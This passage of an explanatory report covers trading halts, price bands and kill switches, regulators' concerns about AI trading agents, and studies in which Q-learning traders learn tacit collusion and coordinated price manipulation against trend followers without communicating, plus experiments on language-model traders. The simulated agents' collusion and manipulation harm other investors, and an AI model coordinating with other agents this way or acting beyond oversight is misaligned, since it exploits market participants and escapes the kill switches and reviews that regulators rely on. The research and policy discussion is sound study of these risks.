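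A pause could still have helped in some markets. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* lists the lack of automatic halts as one reason crypto reacts so strongly to bad news. Halting a coin that had lost almost all its value in minutes, or a token trading 30% below its price elsewhere, would have given buyers time to notice. But a pause on one exchange would have sent sellers to the others, and no authority could have halted every exchange.

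High leverage also makes pauses dangerous, because an exchange can't close a failing position while trading is stopped, and the price elsewhere keeps moving. A trader at 10:1 leverage can absorb a 10% fall before owing more than the deposit, compared with only 1% at 100:1. A five-minute pause like those for US shares could have left many of the most leveraged traders bankrupt when the market reopened, and more traders with winning positions would then have had to cover those debts.

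## Circuit breakers, kill switches and trading controls

Stock market regulators in the US and Europe have the authority over trading that was missing in the crypto crash, and they have added controls after most big accidents. Some controls apply to a single firm, others to a single stock or the whole market. Each relies on specific information and applies only to specific people.

| Control | Information it relies on | What it can stop |
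|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade checks | One customer's orders and limits | That customer's orders |
| Kill function | One firm's open orders and the programs behind them | One program, or all the firm's orders |
| Price bands | Recent trades and quotes in one share, from every exchange | All trading in that share |
| Market-wide halt | The level of the S&P 500 | All US trading in shares and share options |
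| Trade cancellation | The price of each trade and a fair price to compare it with | Nothing, but it reverses trades afterwards |
| Audit trail | Every order and the customer behind it | Nothing, but it helps investigators |

### Controls on one firm

Under the US market access rule, brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange must check each order before it leaves. Their systems must reject any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or whose price or size looks like a mistake. Knight Capital broke this rule. Its $2 million account limit fell short because it did not block orders.

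European Union rules place more of the duty on the trading firm. The firm must test an algorithm before using it, monitor it while it runs, and have a kill function that can immediately cancel all of the firm's open orders on every trading venue. To stop one algorithm and leave the rest running, the firm has to know which algorithm sent each order.

A kill function cancels orders but leaves the firm with whatever it has already bought or sold short. If Knight's positions grew steadily, stopping the router halfway through the 45 minutes would still have left the firm with about $3.3 billion of unwanted positions.

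Checks on individual firms also do little about failures that arise between them. A pre-trade check would probably have passed all of the mutual fund company's orders in the Flash Crash, because the company could afford the sale and its algorithm split it into small pieces. Kill functions can make such failures worse if many firms use them at once, as the withdrawals from the stock market that afternoon showed.

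### Price bands for one share

After the Flash Crash, US exchanges introduced pauses in the trading of individual shares. These pauses are now part of a system called limit up-limit down (LULD), which stops trades at prices far from a share's recent average. Two data processors combine the trades and quotes from all exchanges. For each share, they calculate a reference price, usually its average trade price over the previous five minutes, and set a price band on either side of it (LULD Plan Operating Committee, *Annual Report for 2025*, 2026).

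For shares priced above $3, the bands are 5% above and below the reference price for companies in the S&P 500 and Russell 1000 and for heavily traded funds, and 10% for most others. Cheaper shares have wider bands. In the last 25 minutes of the day, the bands double for the large companies and heavily traded funds.

Suppose a large company's reference price is $25, so its bands are $23.75 and $26.25. Nobody may sell below $23.75. If the lowest offer drops to that price, and buyers don't accept or sellers don't cancel all the offers there within 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause on every exchange. The LULD Plan allows that exchange to extend the pause by another five minutes.

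Shares hit their bands in this way 97,195 times in 2025. Of these cases, 10,763 led to a pause, or about 43 pauses per trading day. The rest, nearly nine in ten, ended within 15 seconds without one. The committee, which consists of the exchanges and FINRA, saw no need to change the bands. Its figures do not show how far prices would have moved without them.

The bands don't stop most mini flash crashes, because a 0.8% move is well inside them. They also don't stop a steady decline, because the reference price falls with the share price. Suppose a share starts at $100, trades evenly and loses $1 every minute. After 20 minutes it is at $80, the average of the last five minutes is about $82.50, and the lower band is at around $78 or $79, so the share has lost a fifth of its value without triggering a pause.

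A pause in one share can also obstruct trading in others, as when halts kept arbitrageurs out of underpriced funds on 24 August 2015.

These bands apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., but the SEC has approved plans by several exchanges to trade for 23 hours a day, five days a week. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) adds overnight bands, which the exchanges expect to introduce on 6 December 2026. The lower band will be 20% below the closing price or the last sale at 7:45 p.m., whichever is lower, and the upper band 20% above whichever is higher. If a share closes at $50 and last trades at $48, it can trade between $38.40 and $60 overnight.

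Hitting an overnight band will not trigger an automatic pause. The listing exchange can halt the share, but the halt lasts until the overnight session ends at 4 a.m. The SEC prefers to reopen trading when more buyers and sellers are present. The exchanges call these rules a first phase and plan to revise them once they have data on overnight trading.

### Halts for the whole market

US exchanges adopted market-wide halts in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022), which made the current version permanent, describes their history. At first, trading stopped for one hour if the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 250 points (then 12%) and for two hours if it fell 400 points (then 19%). The thresholds stayed the same while share prices rose, so by July 1996 a fall of only 4.5% was enough to trigger the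 one-hour halt.

In 1997 regulators raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points. On 27 October that year the Dow fell 350 points, or about 4.5%, and trading stopped for 30 minutes. Soon after trading resumed, the fall reached 550 points, or about 7%, and trading stopped again. The industry thought neither fall justified a halt. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading* reports the concern that such early halts might spark panic selling. In 1998 the SEC approved thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%.

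The thresholds in force during the Flash Crash were too high to halt trading, as the market was down about 9% at its lowest point. In 2012 the SEC approved the current thresholds, which exchanges recalculate daily from the previous close of the S&P 500.

| Fall in the S&P 500 from the previous close | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
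| 20% | Markets close for the day | Markets close for the day |

A market-wide halt doesn't require anyone to find out who is selling or why. But it depends on a single index value, which can be wrong. On Monday 24 August 2015, the index was too high because it still included prices from Friday. Trouble that leaves the index roughly unchanged also won't trigger a halt. Share indexes rose on two of the three worst days for quantitative funds in August 2007.

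### Cancelling and tracing trades

Exchanges can cancel trades at prices that were clearly wrong. To be fair, they need a reference price and a threshold that traders know in advance, and traders did not know in advance the threshold applied after the Flash Crash. Cancellation protects the seller, but it also takes a purchase away from someone who was willing to buy when few others were. Price bands reduce the need for cancellation by preventing many of the worst trades.

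After the Flash Crash, investigators also struggled to combine the records of many exchanges. In response, the SEC required the industry to build the consolidated audit trail, a database that tracks orders in US shares and options from the moment a customer places them, including changes and cancellations. Regulators can use it to follow one trader across brokers and exchanges, and could use it to test whether separately owned programs cause mini flash crashes by acting together. But the database excludes futures, so investigators of another crash like that of May 2010 would still have to match it with separate records from the futures exchange.

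### March 2020

The current market-wide halts were first triggered in March 2020, as investors reacted to the spread of COVID-19. The times below are from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by the exchanges and FINRA.

| Date | Time of halt | S&P 500 at its low that day | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
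| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The procedures for halting trading worked. Before each halt, staff at the exchanges and regulators joined a conference call, which stayed open until trading had resumed. Trading stopped promptly in more than 9,000 shares and funds and in nearly all of about 900,000 options. About 5,000 options trades were executed after the four halts had begun, and the exchanges cancelled them. Every S&P 500 company was trading again within 15 minutes after each halt ended.

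There is less agreement about whether the halts calmed the market. The MWCB Working Group concluded that they did, mainly because quoted prices became steadier afterwards. Its members and advisers came from the exchanges and large trading firms such as Citadel Securities and Virtu, which had an interest in showing that the system worked.

The SEC found this evidence inconclusive. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, so there was almost no earlier trading to compare with. Prices also tend to become steadier as the morning goes on, even without a halt. Some shares' prices became less steady after trading resumed. The SEC accepted only that the halts did no apparent harm, and noted that markets had reopened normally.

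The WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, reported more positive results from detailed trading records. On average, returns stabilized, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after the halts. This is evidence that halts help, but it has the same difficulty, since big falls often slow down without a halt.

An industry task force found one problem with the rule that the E-mini could fall no more than 5% overnight. The E-mini had reached that limit before all three morning halts, so a trader who expected shares to open 8% lower could not see from the futures price whether others agreed. In October 2020 the CME widened the overnight limit to 7%. It also began reopening share-index futures five minutes before the end of a 15-minute stock-market halt, so that traders would have a current price.

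### How a coming halt can speed up selling

A halt can encourage people to sell before it starts, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose an index fund trades at $93.50 and the market will close for the day if the fund drops to $93. An investor who wants to sell expects to get $94 later today if the market stays open, but only $90 tomorrow if it closes. If she thinks the market has a 50% chance of closing, waiting is worth $92 to her, so she should sell now. If she thinks the chance is 80%, waiting is worth only $90.80, and she will accept an even lower price. Her sale pushes the price closer to $93, which gives the next investor more reason to hurry.

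Her incentive to rush depends heavily on the length of the halt. If trading stops for only 15 minutes and she expects to get $93 afterwards, waiting is worth $93.50 at the same 50% chance of a halt, so she has no reason to rush.

The economists Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing modelled a related effect that works through borrowing. Investors who have borrowed to buy shares reduce their positions as the market nears the threshold, because they cannot do so while it is closed. In the model, the breaker lowers prices before any halt begins and makes the market more likely to reach the threshold.

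A circuit breaker seems to have increased selling in China in January 2016. The country's stock exchanges had just introduced the breaker, which paused trading after a large fall in prices and closed the market for the day if the fall reached 7%. Heavy selling triggered it twice in its first week, and the authorities dropped it within days. An advisory group to the SEC later cited Chinese evidence that selling had increased as prices neared the 7% level, because people wanted to trade before the market closed. The group suggested raising the first US threshold to 10%.

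The SEC kept the 7% threshold, partly because of the March 2020 halts. The MWCB Working Group argued that the S&P 500 fell past 7% after each halt but turned back up before 13%, so neither level seemed to attract the price. This is some evidence about the 13% threshold but little about trading just before 7%. The WFE tested that more directly and found that traders held back from aggressive trading. But three of the halts came so soon after the opening that traders hardly had time to rush to trade before them.

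The Chinese and US evidence may not conflict, because the breakers work differently. In China, sellers who waited risked being shut out of the market until the next day, and after the first pause the price did not have far to fall before trading closed. In the US, the first two thresholds are six percentage points apart, and each halts trading for only 15 minutes. Chinese shares were also under heavy pressure for other reasons that week, so some of the selling would probably have happened without the breaker.

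### A pause in one market only

On 7 October 2016 the British pound plunged against the dollar within minutes, early in the Asian trading day, when few dealers are active. The CME paused trading in sterling futures, but trading directly between dealers, which makes up most currency trading, continued. A study by a committee of central banks at the Bank for International Settlements found that the pause may have reduced liquidity in this larger market. Some dealers used the futures price to set their own prices and withdrew when it stopped updating.

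This fits the model of Cespa and Foucault, in which market makers learn about one asset from the price of another. When the risk that nobody can learn about (σ²) is 0.05, selling one unit in market D moves the price by 0.13 if market F is liquid. If F stops trading, market makers learn nothing new from its price. The share of uncertainty that remains rises to 1, and the price move in D becomes (0.05 + 1) / 0.4, or about 2.6, about twenty times as large. Real dealers have other sources of information, so the true effect would be smaller.

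The five-second E-mini pause in May 2010 had the opposite result, and prices recovered after it. One reason may be that US stock traders could still see the prices of the shares themselves. The pause was also very short, and buyers were available once they had time to respond. A controller who can stop only one of several linked markets therefore has to know which market traders rely on for price information, since stopping that one can make the others less liquid.

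### Guardrails for AI agents

The Bank of England insisted for years that existing rules were enough to deal with AI in finance, according to Seers (2026). In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, one of its deputy governors, told a central bankers' meeting in Portugal that these rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She also thought it unrealistic for a person to approve everything an agent does.

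In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. If many agents respond in the same way to the same event, they could make a market fall worse. She asked whether markets need guardrails, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a crash. She also raised the possibility of building public policy goals into the agents' objectives.

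Other officials at the Bank have similar worries. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that such agents might collude and threaten the supply of liquidity. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in November the committee examined how agents at different institutions might react to similar information.

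Existing trading halts cover some of these risks. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 halts trading for everyone, including AI agents, whatever caused the fall. To stop only the agents running on a faulty model, regulators would have to know which orders came from AI agents and which model each agent used. If those agents supplied most of the bids, stopping them could also remove the buyers the market needed.

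The Bank of England's AI Consortium, a group from finance, technology companies and universities, discussed these problems in February 2026. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record the view that agents may act too quickly for the usual procedures around kill switches and circuit breakers. Some members doubted that using a kill switch would always be safe. For example, shutting off a system could also impede payments across the financial system. This concern is plausible, but the minutes do not name the speakers or describe a real case.

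*AI and financial stability* (Danielsson, 2025) similarly argues that although a circuit breaker can suspend trading, a firm that depends on AI to function cannot simply turn the AI off, and that doing so might cause more disruption than leaving it on.

*Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on Bank Underground, a blog by Bank of England staff, suggests that authorities could use payment systems as a kill switch, stopping a harmful agent by cutting off its access to services such as Visa or SWIFT. Other users' payments could continue, but only if the payment companies could tell the agent's transactions from everyone else's.

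Some consortium members questioned whether AI creates risks that older trading algorithms did not. Others replied that AI systems can respond differently to the same situation, which traditional programs generally do not. This makes testing before use less reliable. If an agent behaves dangerously in one out of every 1,000 runs of a scenario, it will pass 100 independent test runs about 90% of the time. A thousand copies facing that scenario would produce one dangerous response on average, but could produce many at once if their errors were related.

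At the June meeting of the Bank of England's AI Consortium, members drew attention to failures too slow to trigger a trading halt (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). They said related errors might spread gradually through many firms and become apparent only when someone compares the firms. A price threshold would not detect this. Members wanted firms to keep agents within clearly defined limits and regulators to have a view across firms, and some suggested a standard way to report AI incidents.

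A kill switch is much safer to use if something else can take over the work. Breeden asked, in connection with cyber attacks, whether important firms need completely separate backup systems, or arrangements for one institution to provide another's basic functions, as Ukrainian banks have had since 2022. Either could also let a bank switch off a faulty AI system without stopping its customers' payments, provided the backup did not run on the same model.

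## Reinforcement-learning traders in simulated markets

One worry at the Bank of England is that AI trading agents might collude by ceasing to compete with each other and profiting at other traders' expense. People who collude usually have to communicate first, but simulations suggest that learning programs can reach a similar outcome without communicating. It is uncertain how far this applies to real markets.

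The idea comes from research on pricing goods. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and three co-authors let learning programs set prices for competing sellers in a simulated market. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, and they sustained the higher prices by temporarily cutting prices whenever one seller undercut the others.

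Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) moved the experiment to a financial market in their working paper *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. As of July 2025, the *American Economic Review* had asked them to revise it.

### How Q-learning works

Both studies use Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that stores experience in a table. Each row of the table is a state, which is a situation the program can observe, and each column is an action it can take. The entry Q(s,a) estimates the total profit, now and later, from taking action a in state s. After each action, the program records its profit, observes the new state s′ and updates that one entry:

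Q(s,a) becomes (1 − α) × Q(s,a) + α × [profit + ρ × max Q(s′,a′)]

Here α is the weight on the latest experience, and ρ is how much a profit in the next period counts compared with the same profit now. The term max Q(s′,a′) is the highest entry in the new state's row, which is the program's estimate of what it can earn from that state on.

Dou and colleagues set the learning rate α to 0.01 and the discount factor ρ to 0.95. Suppose an entry is 1,080, the value of a steady profit of 54 per period at this ρ (54 / 0.05). The program takes the action, earns 74, and reaches a state whose best entry is also 1,080. The profit and the new state are together worth 74 + 0.95 × 1,080 = 1,100, but this single good period raises the entry only slightly, to 0.99 × 1,080 + 0.01 × 1,100 = 1,080.2.

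The program usually takes the action with the highest entry (exploitation). Sometimes it picks an action at random (exploration), because it can't learn what an action is worth without trying it. Random choices become rarer over time and eventually almost stop. The table contains no information about why an action made money or about the other traders in the market.

### The simulated market

The market extends a 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle. In each period, traders buy and sell a new asset that, like an option about to expire, pays out its true value at the end of the period. In the main experiment, two Q-learning programs play informed speculators, who know this value in advance. Noise traders buy or sell random amounts.

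A third group of investors ignores news about the asset, buying when the price is below its long-run average and selling when it is above. They could be pension funds that hedge their risks, or people who trade on price charts. A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders, but not who placed each order. It sets a price that keeps its own holdings small and stays close to the asset's likely value.

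Each speculator program observes the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price, then chooses one of 15 order sizes. The table below shows why the two speculators might benefit from placing smaller orders. It assumes the asset is worth 1 more than its average value and that each unit bought raises the price by 0.002, about the rate in the main experiment.

| What the speculators do | Units bought | Rise in price | Profits |
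|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 167 and 167 | 0.67 | 56 and 56 |
| Both hold back, as a cartel would | 125 and 125 | 0.50 | 62.5 and 62.5 |
| One holds back and the other takes advantage | 125 and 188 | 0.63 | 47 and 70 |

Both traders earn more if both hold back, because they push the price up less. But if one holds back, the other earns even more by buying heavily. Two traders who each care only about this period's profit therefore end up with the outcome in the first row.

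Dou and colleagues call an outcome collusive if the speculators earn more than in the first row and each could gain in the short run, at the other's expense, by trading more aggressively. This definition does not require an agreement or intent to collude.

Each experiment ran 1,000 times, and every run continued until no program had changed its strategy for a million periods. With little noise trading, the programs captured about three-quarters of the gap between competitive and cartel profits. Their profits were roughly 10% above the competitive level, compared with 12.5% for a perfect cartel.

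### Holding back under threat

When noise traders do little, last period's price shows how aggressively the programs traded. If the asset was worth 1 more than average, a price rise of 0.50 meant both programs had held back, while a rise of 0.63 meant one had traded more aggressively. The programs learned to hold back after a modest price move and to trade aggressively after a large one. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy, and it makes cheating unprofitable because profits fall in the next period.

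The programs arrived at this strategy by trial and error. Early on, when all of them often acted at random, aggressive trading earned the most. As random choices became rarer, the programs traded aggressively against each other, which lowered their profits and, in turn, the entries for aggressive trading. Eventually, the entries for holding back were higher in states where the last price move was modest. When both programs held back, the next price move was modest too, so they returned to the same kind of state and earned good profits again.

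Dou and colleagues tested this explanation by forcing one trained program to trade harder for one period. It earned more and its rival earned less. In the next period both traded aggressively and earned less than usual, and the response was weaker in the period after that.

In another test, an unexpected noise order moved the price against the speculators. An order equal to 0.25% of a speculator's usual order had no effect on later trading, while orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all led to similarly aggressive trading in the next period. The response seems to start once the order passes a threshold, rather than growing gradually with its size.

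The most convincing test hid the previous period's price from the programs. They could no longer detect when a rival traded aggressively, and their extra profits disappeared.

### Holding back by mistake

When noise traders trade heavily, the price is a poor guide to what the speculators did, so price-trigger strategies don't work. The programs still earned more than the competitive level, but only because they had undervalued aggressive trading.

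Suppose the entry for an aggressive order is 1,080.2 and the entry for a cautious one is 1,080. The program places the aggressive order, but noise traders happen to buy at the same time and push up the price, so it earns only 14. The aggressive entry drops to about 1,079.8, so the program switches to the cautious order. The aggressive entry then stays too low until the program randomly tries that order again. If noise traders had sold instead, the aggressive entry would have risen too high, but the program would have kept placing the aggressive order and later results would have corrected the estimate.

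Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck. Larger orders gain and lose more from random price moves, so traders are more likely to drop aggressive strategies too early. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning. They describe the price-trigger route as "artificial intelligence" and the over-pruning route as "artificial stupidity".

When the researchers forced one program to trade more aggressively in a noisy market, it earned more at its rival's expense, as before. But the rival did not react, and the first program went back to its cautious orders in the next period. Calvano and his co-authors would probably not call the cautious trading collusion, because no threat of retaliation sustains it.

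Over-pruning also occurred at low noise when there were few investors who ignore news. The market maker then concentrates on estimating the asset's value, so the speculators must trade cautiously to avoid revealing their information, and random orders dominate the price.

More noise reduced the programs' profits on the price-trigger route but raised them under over-pruning, so profits were lowest at moderate noise. Dou and colleagues report that profits stayed above the competitive level at all noise levels, whereas Goldstein summarizes the same results as showing collusion at low and high noise "but not in the middle". Placing more weight on future profits increased collusion on the price-trigger route, because the threat of lower profits later then matters more, but had little effect on over-pruning. More speculators generally reduced collusion on both routes.

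### Who pays

When speculators hold back, prices reflect less of what they know. In the example, the price reflects two-thirds of the asset's extra value if the speculators compete and half if they act as a cartel. Dou and colleagues measure price informativeness by how much the speculators' combined orders vary relative to the noise traders' orders. By this measure, a full cartel in the example would make prices about 44% less informative than competition would.

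Dou and colleagues also found that more collusion meant lower liquidity and larger pricing errors on both routes. They measure liquidity by how little a random order changes the market maker's holdings.

At low noise, the two speculators earned about 54 each per period, and the investors who ignore news lost about 108. At high noise, the speculators earned the same, but those investors lost about 88 and noise traders lost about 20. The market maker roughly broke even in both cases. Competing speculators would have earned about 49 each, so most of these losses would occur without collusion, and the harm from collusion in this market is fairly small.

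Regulators might consider limiting what trading programs can remember, since the price-trigger strategy depends on the last price. Dou and colleagues warn that such limits could make over-pruning worse, because simpler programs may learn less accurately.

### Programs that plan ahead

The programs in the first paper learn only from their own past experience. In a second paper, the same researchers added planning, so a program can consider how its current trades will change the market later. Dou presented the paper in March 2026 (Dou 2026, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*).

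This market includes trend followers, as well as arbitrageurs with limited means to correct mispricing. The speculator programs learned to buy together after good news until the price exceeded the asset's value, then to sell together to the trend followers. They could do the reverse after bad news.

Suppose an asset's value rises from 100 to 105. The programs buy at an average of 104, trend followers join in and push the price to 112, and the programs sell at an average of 109, making 5 a share. A trend follower who bought at 111 loses 6 a share when the price falls back to 105.

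This is harder to coordinate than trading less, for two reasons. Once the price is far above value, each program gains by selling before the others. If the price never rises far, there is little profit to lose, so the threat of punishment is weak. According to Dou, when trend following was strong, the programs overcame both problems without communicating, using a more elaborate version of the price-trigger strategy.

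Wellman had asked whether a learning program could discover spoofing on its own. These programs discovered a different form of manipulation without being told to manipulate prices. But the researchers gave them the ability to plan and a market in which trend followers were easy to exploit. Real trend followers who kept losing money this way would probably change their strategy or leave the market.

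Learning programs do not always destabilize prices. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) summarizes another paper by Dou and co-authors, in which arbitrageur programs receive imprecise information about an asset. In some markets the programs fail to coordinate, which makes prices more stable, and in others they learn to ride bubbles together.

### Do the results apply to real markets?

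Goldstein argues that these experiments largely avoid the problem of external validity, which is whether results hold outside the laboratory. Human volunteers may act differently in a laboratory than at work, but AI agents, he says, "do not know the difference between the two", so the results are quite credible as a guide to real markets. In his slides for the same forum, he says more cautiously that experiments with AI are "less subject" to such concerns.

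He is right that a Q-learning program will not behave differently because someone is watching, because the same table and observations produce the same order. But external validity also depends on whether the simulated market resembles a real one, where the experiments are much weaker. An earlier draft of the first paper describes it as a qualitative proof of concept.

The simulated market is simple. Only the two speculators know the asset's exact value, each asset lasts for one period, and the rules never change. In the main low-noise experiment, the typical noise order is about a thousandth the size of a speculator's. The price-trigger route remained the main one only while noise orders were no more than a few percent of the size of a speculator's. Real markets probably rarely have so little noise trading, so this route may be uncommon in practice.

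Over-pruning can arise under more ordinary conditions, but it seems easier for a competitor to exploit. In the simulations, a program that traded more aggressively earned more, and its rival did not retaliate. A firm with better software, or a person who noticed the missed profits, could do the same. Dou and colleagues argued in the earlier draft that firms would avoid better algorithms because rivals would adopt better ones too, shrinking everyone's profits. This is hard to believe, given how much high-frequency trading firms have spent to be microseconds faster than each other.

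The programs also learn very slowly, over runs that lasted from about 20 million to 50 billion periods. During US market hours, that would take between three and 8,500 years at one trade per second, or between six hours and more than eight years at one trade per millisecond. In conference slides that share the paper's title, Yang (2025) describes the paper's question as how the programs behave once learning has stabilized. Real markets may change before learning programs reach that point.

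Dou and colleagues reply that firms often train programs in simulated markets before using them with real money. This would save time, but each firm would train its program without access to its rivals' programs, whereas the speculators in the experiments learned alongside each other from the start, with the same algorithm and settings. A threat that one program has learned to make has no effect if the other has never learned to respond to it. Collusion seems more likely among firms that buy their trading software from the same supplier.

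Collusion persisted over a broad range of learning and exploration rates, but its strength varied. In the earlier draft, the profits from over-pruning rose with the learning rate α, which sets how much weight the programs put on recent experience. An engineer who chose a higher α for unrelated reasons could therefore increase collusion without knowing it.

The effects of learning programs can also depend on the market. In a model by Banerjee and Szydlowski (2025), a single Q-learning trader among rational investors makes prices more volatile but can still leave investors better off on average if they have a strong need to share risks. The type of program matters too. In an experiment on when investors withdraw money from a fund, Q-learning programs and language models behaved quite differently.

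The experiments are therefore good evidence that learning programs can learn to hold back or manipulate prices together without communicating. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, which is hard to check because trading firms are secretive.

### Coordination that nobody wrote

In the column *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and the programs made no agreement. This is a fair point about the word, but it does not affect the finding that the programs earned more than competitive profits. It also points to a gap in the law, because authorities that investigate collusion usually look for communication or shared intent, and here they would find neither.

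Many fixed-rule programs also acted together in August 2007 and May 2010, but they did so because people had given them similar instructions or because they reacted to the same falling prices. In these simulations, the programs learned their strategy from experience with each other. Aldridge and Krawciw point out that neither automatic checks on trading rules nor any review of intent can detect such coordination.

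Testing a program alone would also miss a price-trigger strategy. A regulator that could run several firms' programs together could repeat the experimenters' test by making one program briefly trade harder and checking whether the others retaliate. This test would not detect over-pruning, because the programs do not retaliate in that case. To detect over-pruning, the regulator would need to know how hard the programs would trade if they were competing, which is much easier to calculate in a simulated market than in a real one.

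## Language-model agents as traders

A Q-learning program learns about a market only by trading in it, whereas a language model can make a sensible trade in its first round because its training text includes textbook accounts of bubbles and bank runs. In most experiments so far, language models have joined runs less often than Q-learning programs and copied each other less than people do. But most of these experiments used models released in early 2025 or before, and few tested what happens when many agents make the same mistake.

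### Leaving a fund early

*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, gives the most direct comparison of the two kinds of AI. The AI investors own shares in a mutual fund, and each decides whether to redeem its shares for cash before the fund's investment pays off. Early redemptions hurt those who stay, because the fund has to sell assets cheaply to raise the cash.

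Suppose a fund has 100 investors with $1 each, and 40 of them can redeem early for $1 each. Because the fund has to sell quickly, it must sell $1.25 of assets to raise each $1. If all 40 redeem, it sells $50 of assets, leaving the other 60 investors with $50, or about 83 cents each. If the remaining assets then grow by 10%, each of the 60 gets about 92 cents, less than the $1 paid to those who left. If nobody redeems early, the same growth gives everyone $1.10.

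At 10% growth, the best choice therefore depends on what the others do. If the assets will grow by more than 20%, staying is best whatever the others do, and if the assets will shrink, leaving is. For the game in the paper, economic theory likewise predicts that everyone will redeem when the fund's prospects are weak and stay when they are strong, and that either outcome is possible in between.

In the simplest version of the game, both kinds of AI did what theory predicts when prospects were clearly weak or clearly strong. In the middle range, the Q-learning programs settled on a shared cut-off, redeeming below it and staying above it. Some of the language models redeemed while others stayed, although all had the same instructions.

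Anand and colleagues examined the reasoning the models wrote before deciding. Each choice made sense given the model's guess about the other investors, but the guesses differed. Human investors often share conventions that help them make similar guesses, but the models lacked such conventions. A model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer, so this explanation is less certain than the split in their choices.

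A partial exit does less damage than a full one. In the example, if 20 people leave and the assets grow by 10%, those who stay still get about $1.03. But a fund manager cannot easily predict how much cash to keep ready.

The researchers then added a risk that the investment would fail completely. An investor who cares only about the average return should ignore this risk if the average stays the same, and the language models did ignore it. But the Q-learning programs redeemed far too often. Anand and colleagues' *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a shorter account of the work, reports that all the Q-learning programs redeemed even when the fund's prospects were strong.

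The researchers call the cause the hot stove effect, because someone who has burned a hand may avoid the stove even when it is cold. An occasional large loss discourages the programs from staying in the fund, much as in the over-pruning that Dou and colleagues found. Too much caution raised the traders' profits in that study, but here it causes a run on a sound fund.

Less precise information made the language models easier to predict. When each investor saw only a slightly inaccurate private signal of the fund's prospects, the models redeemed if their signal fell below a common cut-off, close to the one theory predicts. An investor with a low signal can infer that others probably have low signals too, which gives everyone the same basis for guessing what others will do. The Q-learning programs still redeemed too much.

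### Herding and bubbles

The other main experiments compare language models with people. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve working paper, used language models to repeat an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino ran with 32 financial professionals. Each trader received a private signal, shown as a colour, about whether an asset was likely to be worth a lot or a little, and could also see how others had traded. A trader herds by ignoring the signal and following the market.

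Hansen and Lee gave the same instructions to four models from 2024 and early 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. Depending on the version of the experiment, the models followed their private signals in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. The models disregarded their signals because of earlier trades in 0–9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people. When the models did so, they usually traded against the market trend.

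The paper calls it rational for traders to follow their private signals, but this isn't always the most profitable choice. Earlier trades reveal something about other traders' signals, and this information sometimes outweighs a trader's own signal. The models put too much weight on their own signals and sometimes lost money as a result.

Hansen and Lee therefore ran another version with extra guidance on maximizing profit, which a trading firm would probably provide. The models then disregarded their signals when doing so was profitable. Hansen and Lee write in the abstract that such guidance can make models herd "optimally", but in the introduction that the models "still remain reluctant" to herd. So it would be an exaggeration to say that models told to maximize profit herd as much as people do.

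Herding can also be dangerous when it is profitable. If every trader correctly concludes that the others know something, they may all sell at once, and the price can fall too far and then jump back when new information arrives. The firms most likely to fine-tune a model for profit are also likely to trade heavily, so the results for unguided models may understate the risk.

Hansen and Lee also changed the colour names used for the signals, which were neutral in the original experiment. The results were similar when green meant good news and red meant bad news. When they swapped the two, the models made very few rational decisions, even though the instructions explained what each colour meant. The models had apparently learned the usual associations of red and green from human writing, and these outweighed the instructions.

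*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models create price bubbles. Traders could hold cash, which earned 5% interest per period, or buy a share that paid a dividend of 0.40 or 1.00 with equal probability. After 30 periods, the experimenters bought back every share for 14. Since 14 in cash earns 0.70 per period, the same as the average dividend, the share was worth 14 throughout. Anyone who paid much more was hoping to resell it at an even higher price.

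The researchers ran three markets for each of six models, with 20 copies of the same model in each. They also ran three markets that mixed all six models and 19 markets with people (Caltech students and staff, and online volunteers). The table converts their measure of pricing error into a typical distance of prices from 14.

| Traders | Typical distance of the price from 14 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
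| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | Price stayed near 14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | Price stayed near 14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | Price fell well below 14, then recovered |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 | Small bubble, then a fall below 14 |
| All six models together | 2.4 | Near 14 in two markets, a bubble in the third |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | Bubble and crash |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | Price kept rising, with no crash |
| People | 20.7 | Large bubble |

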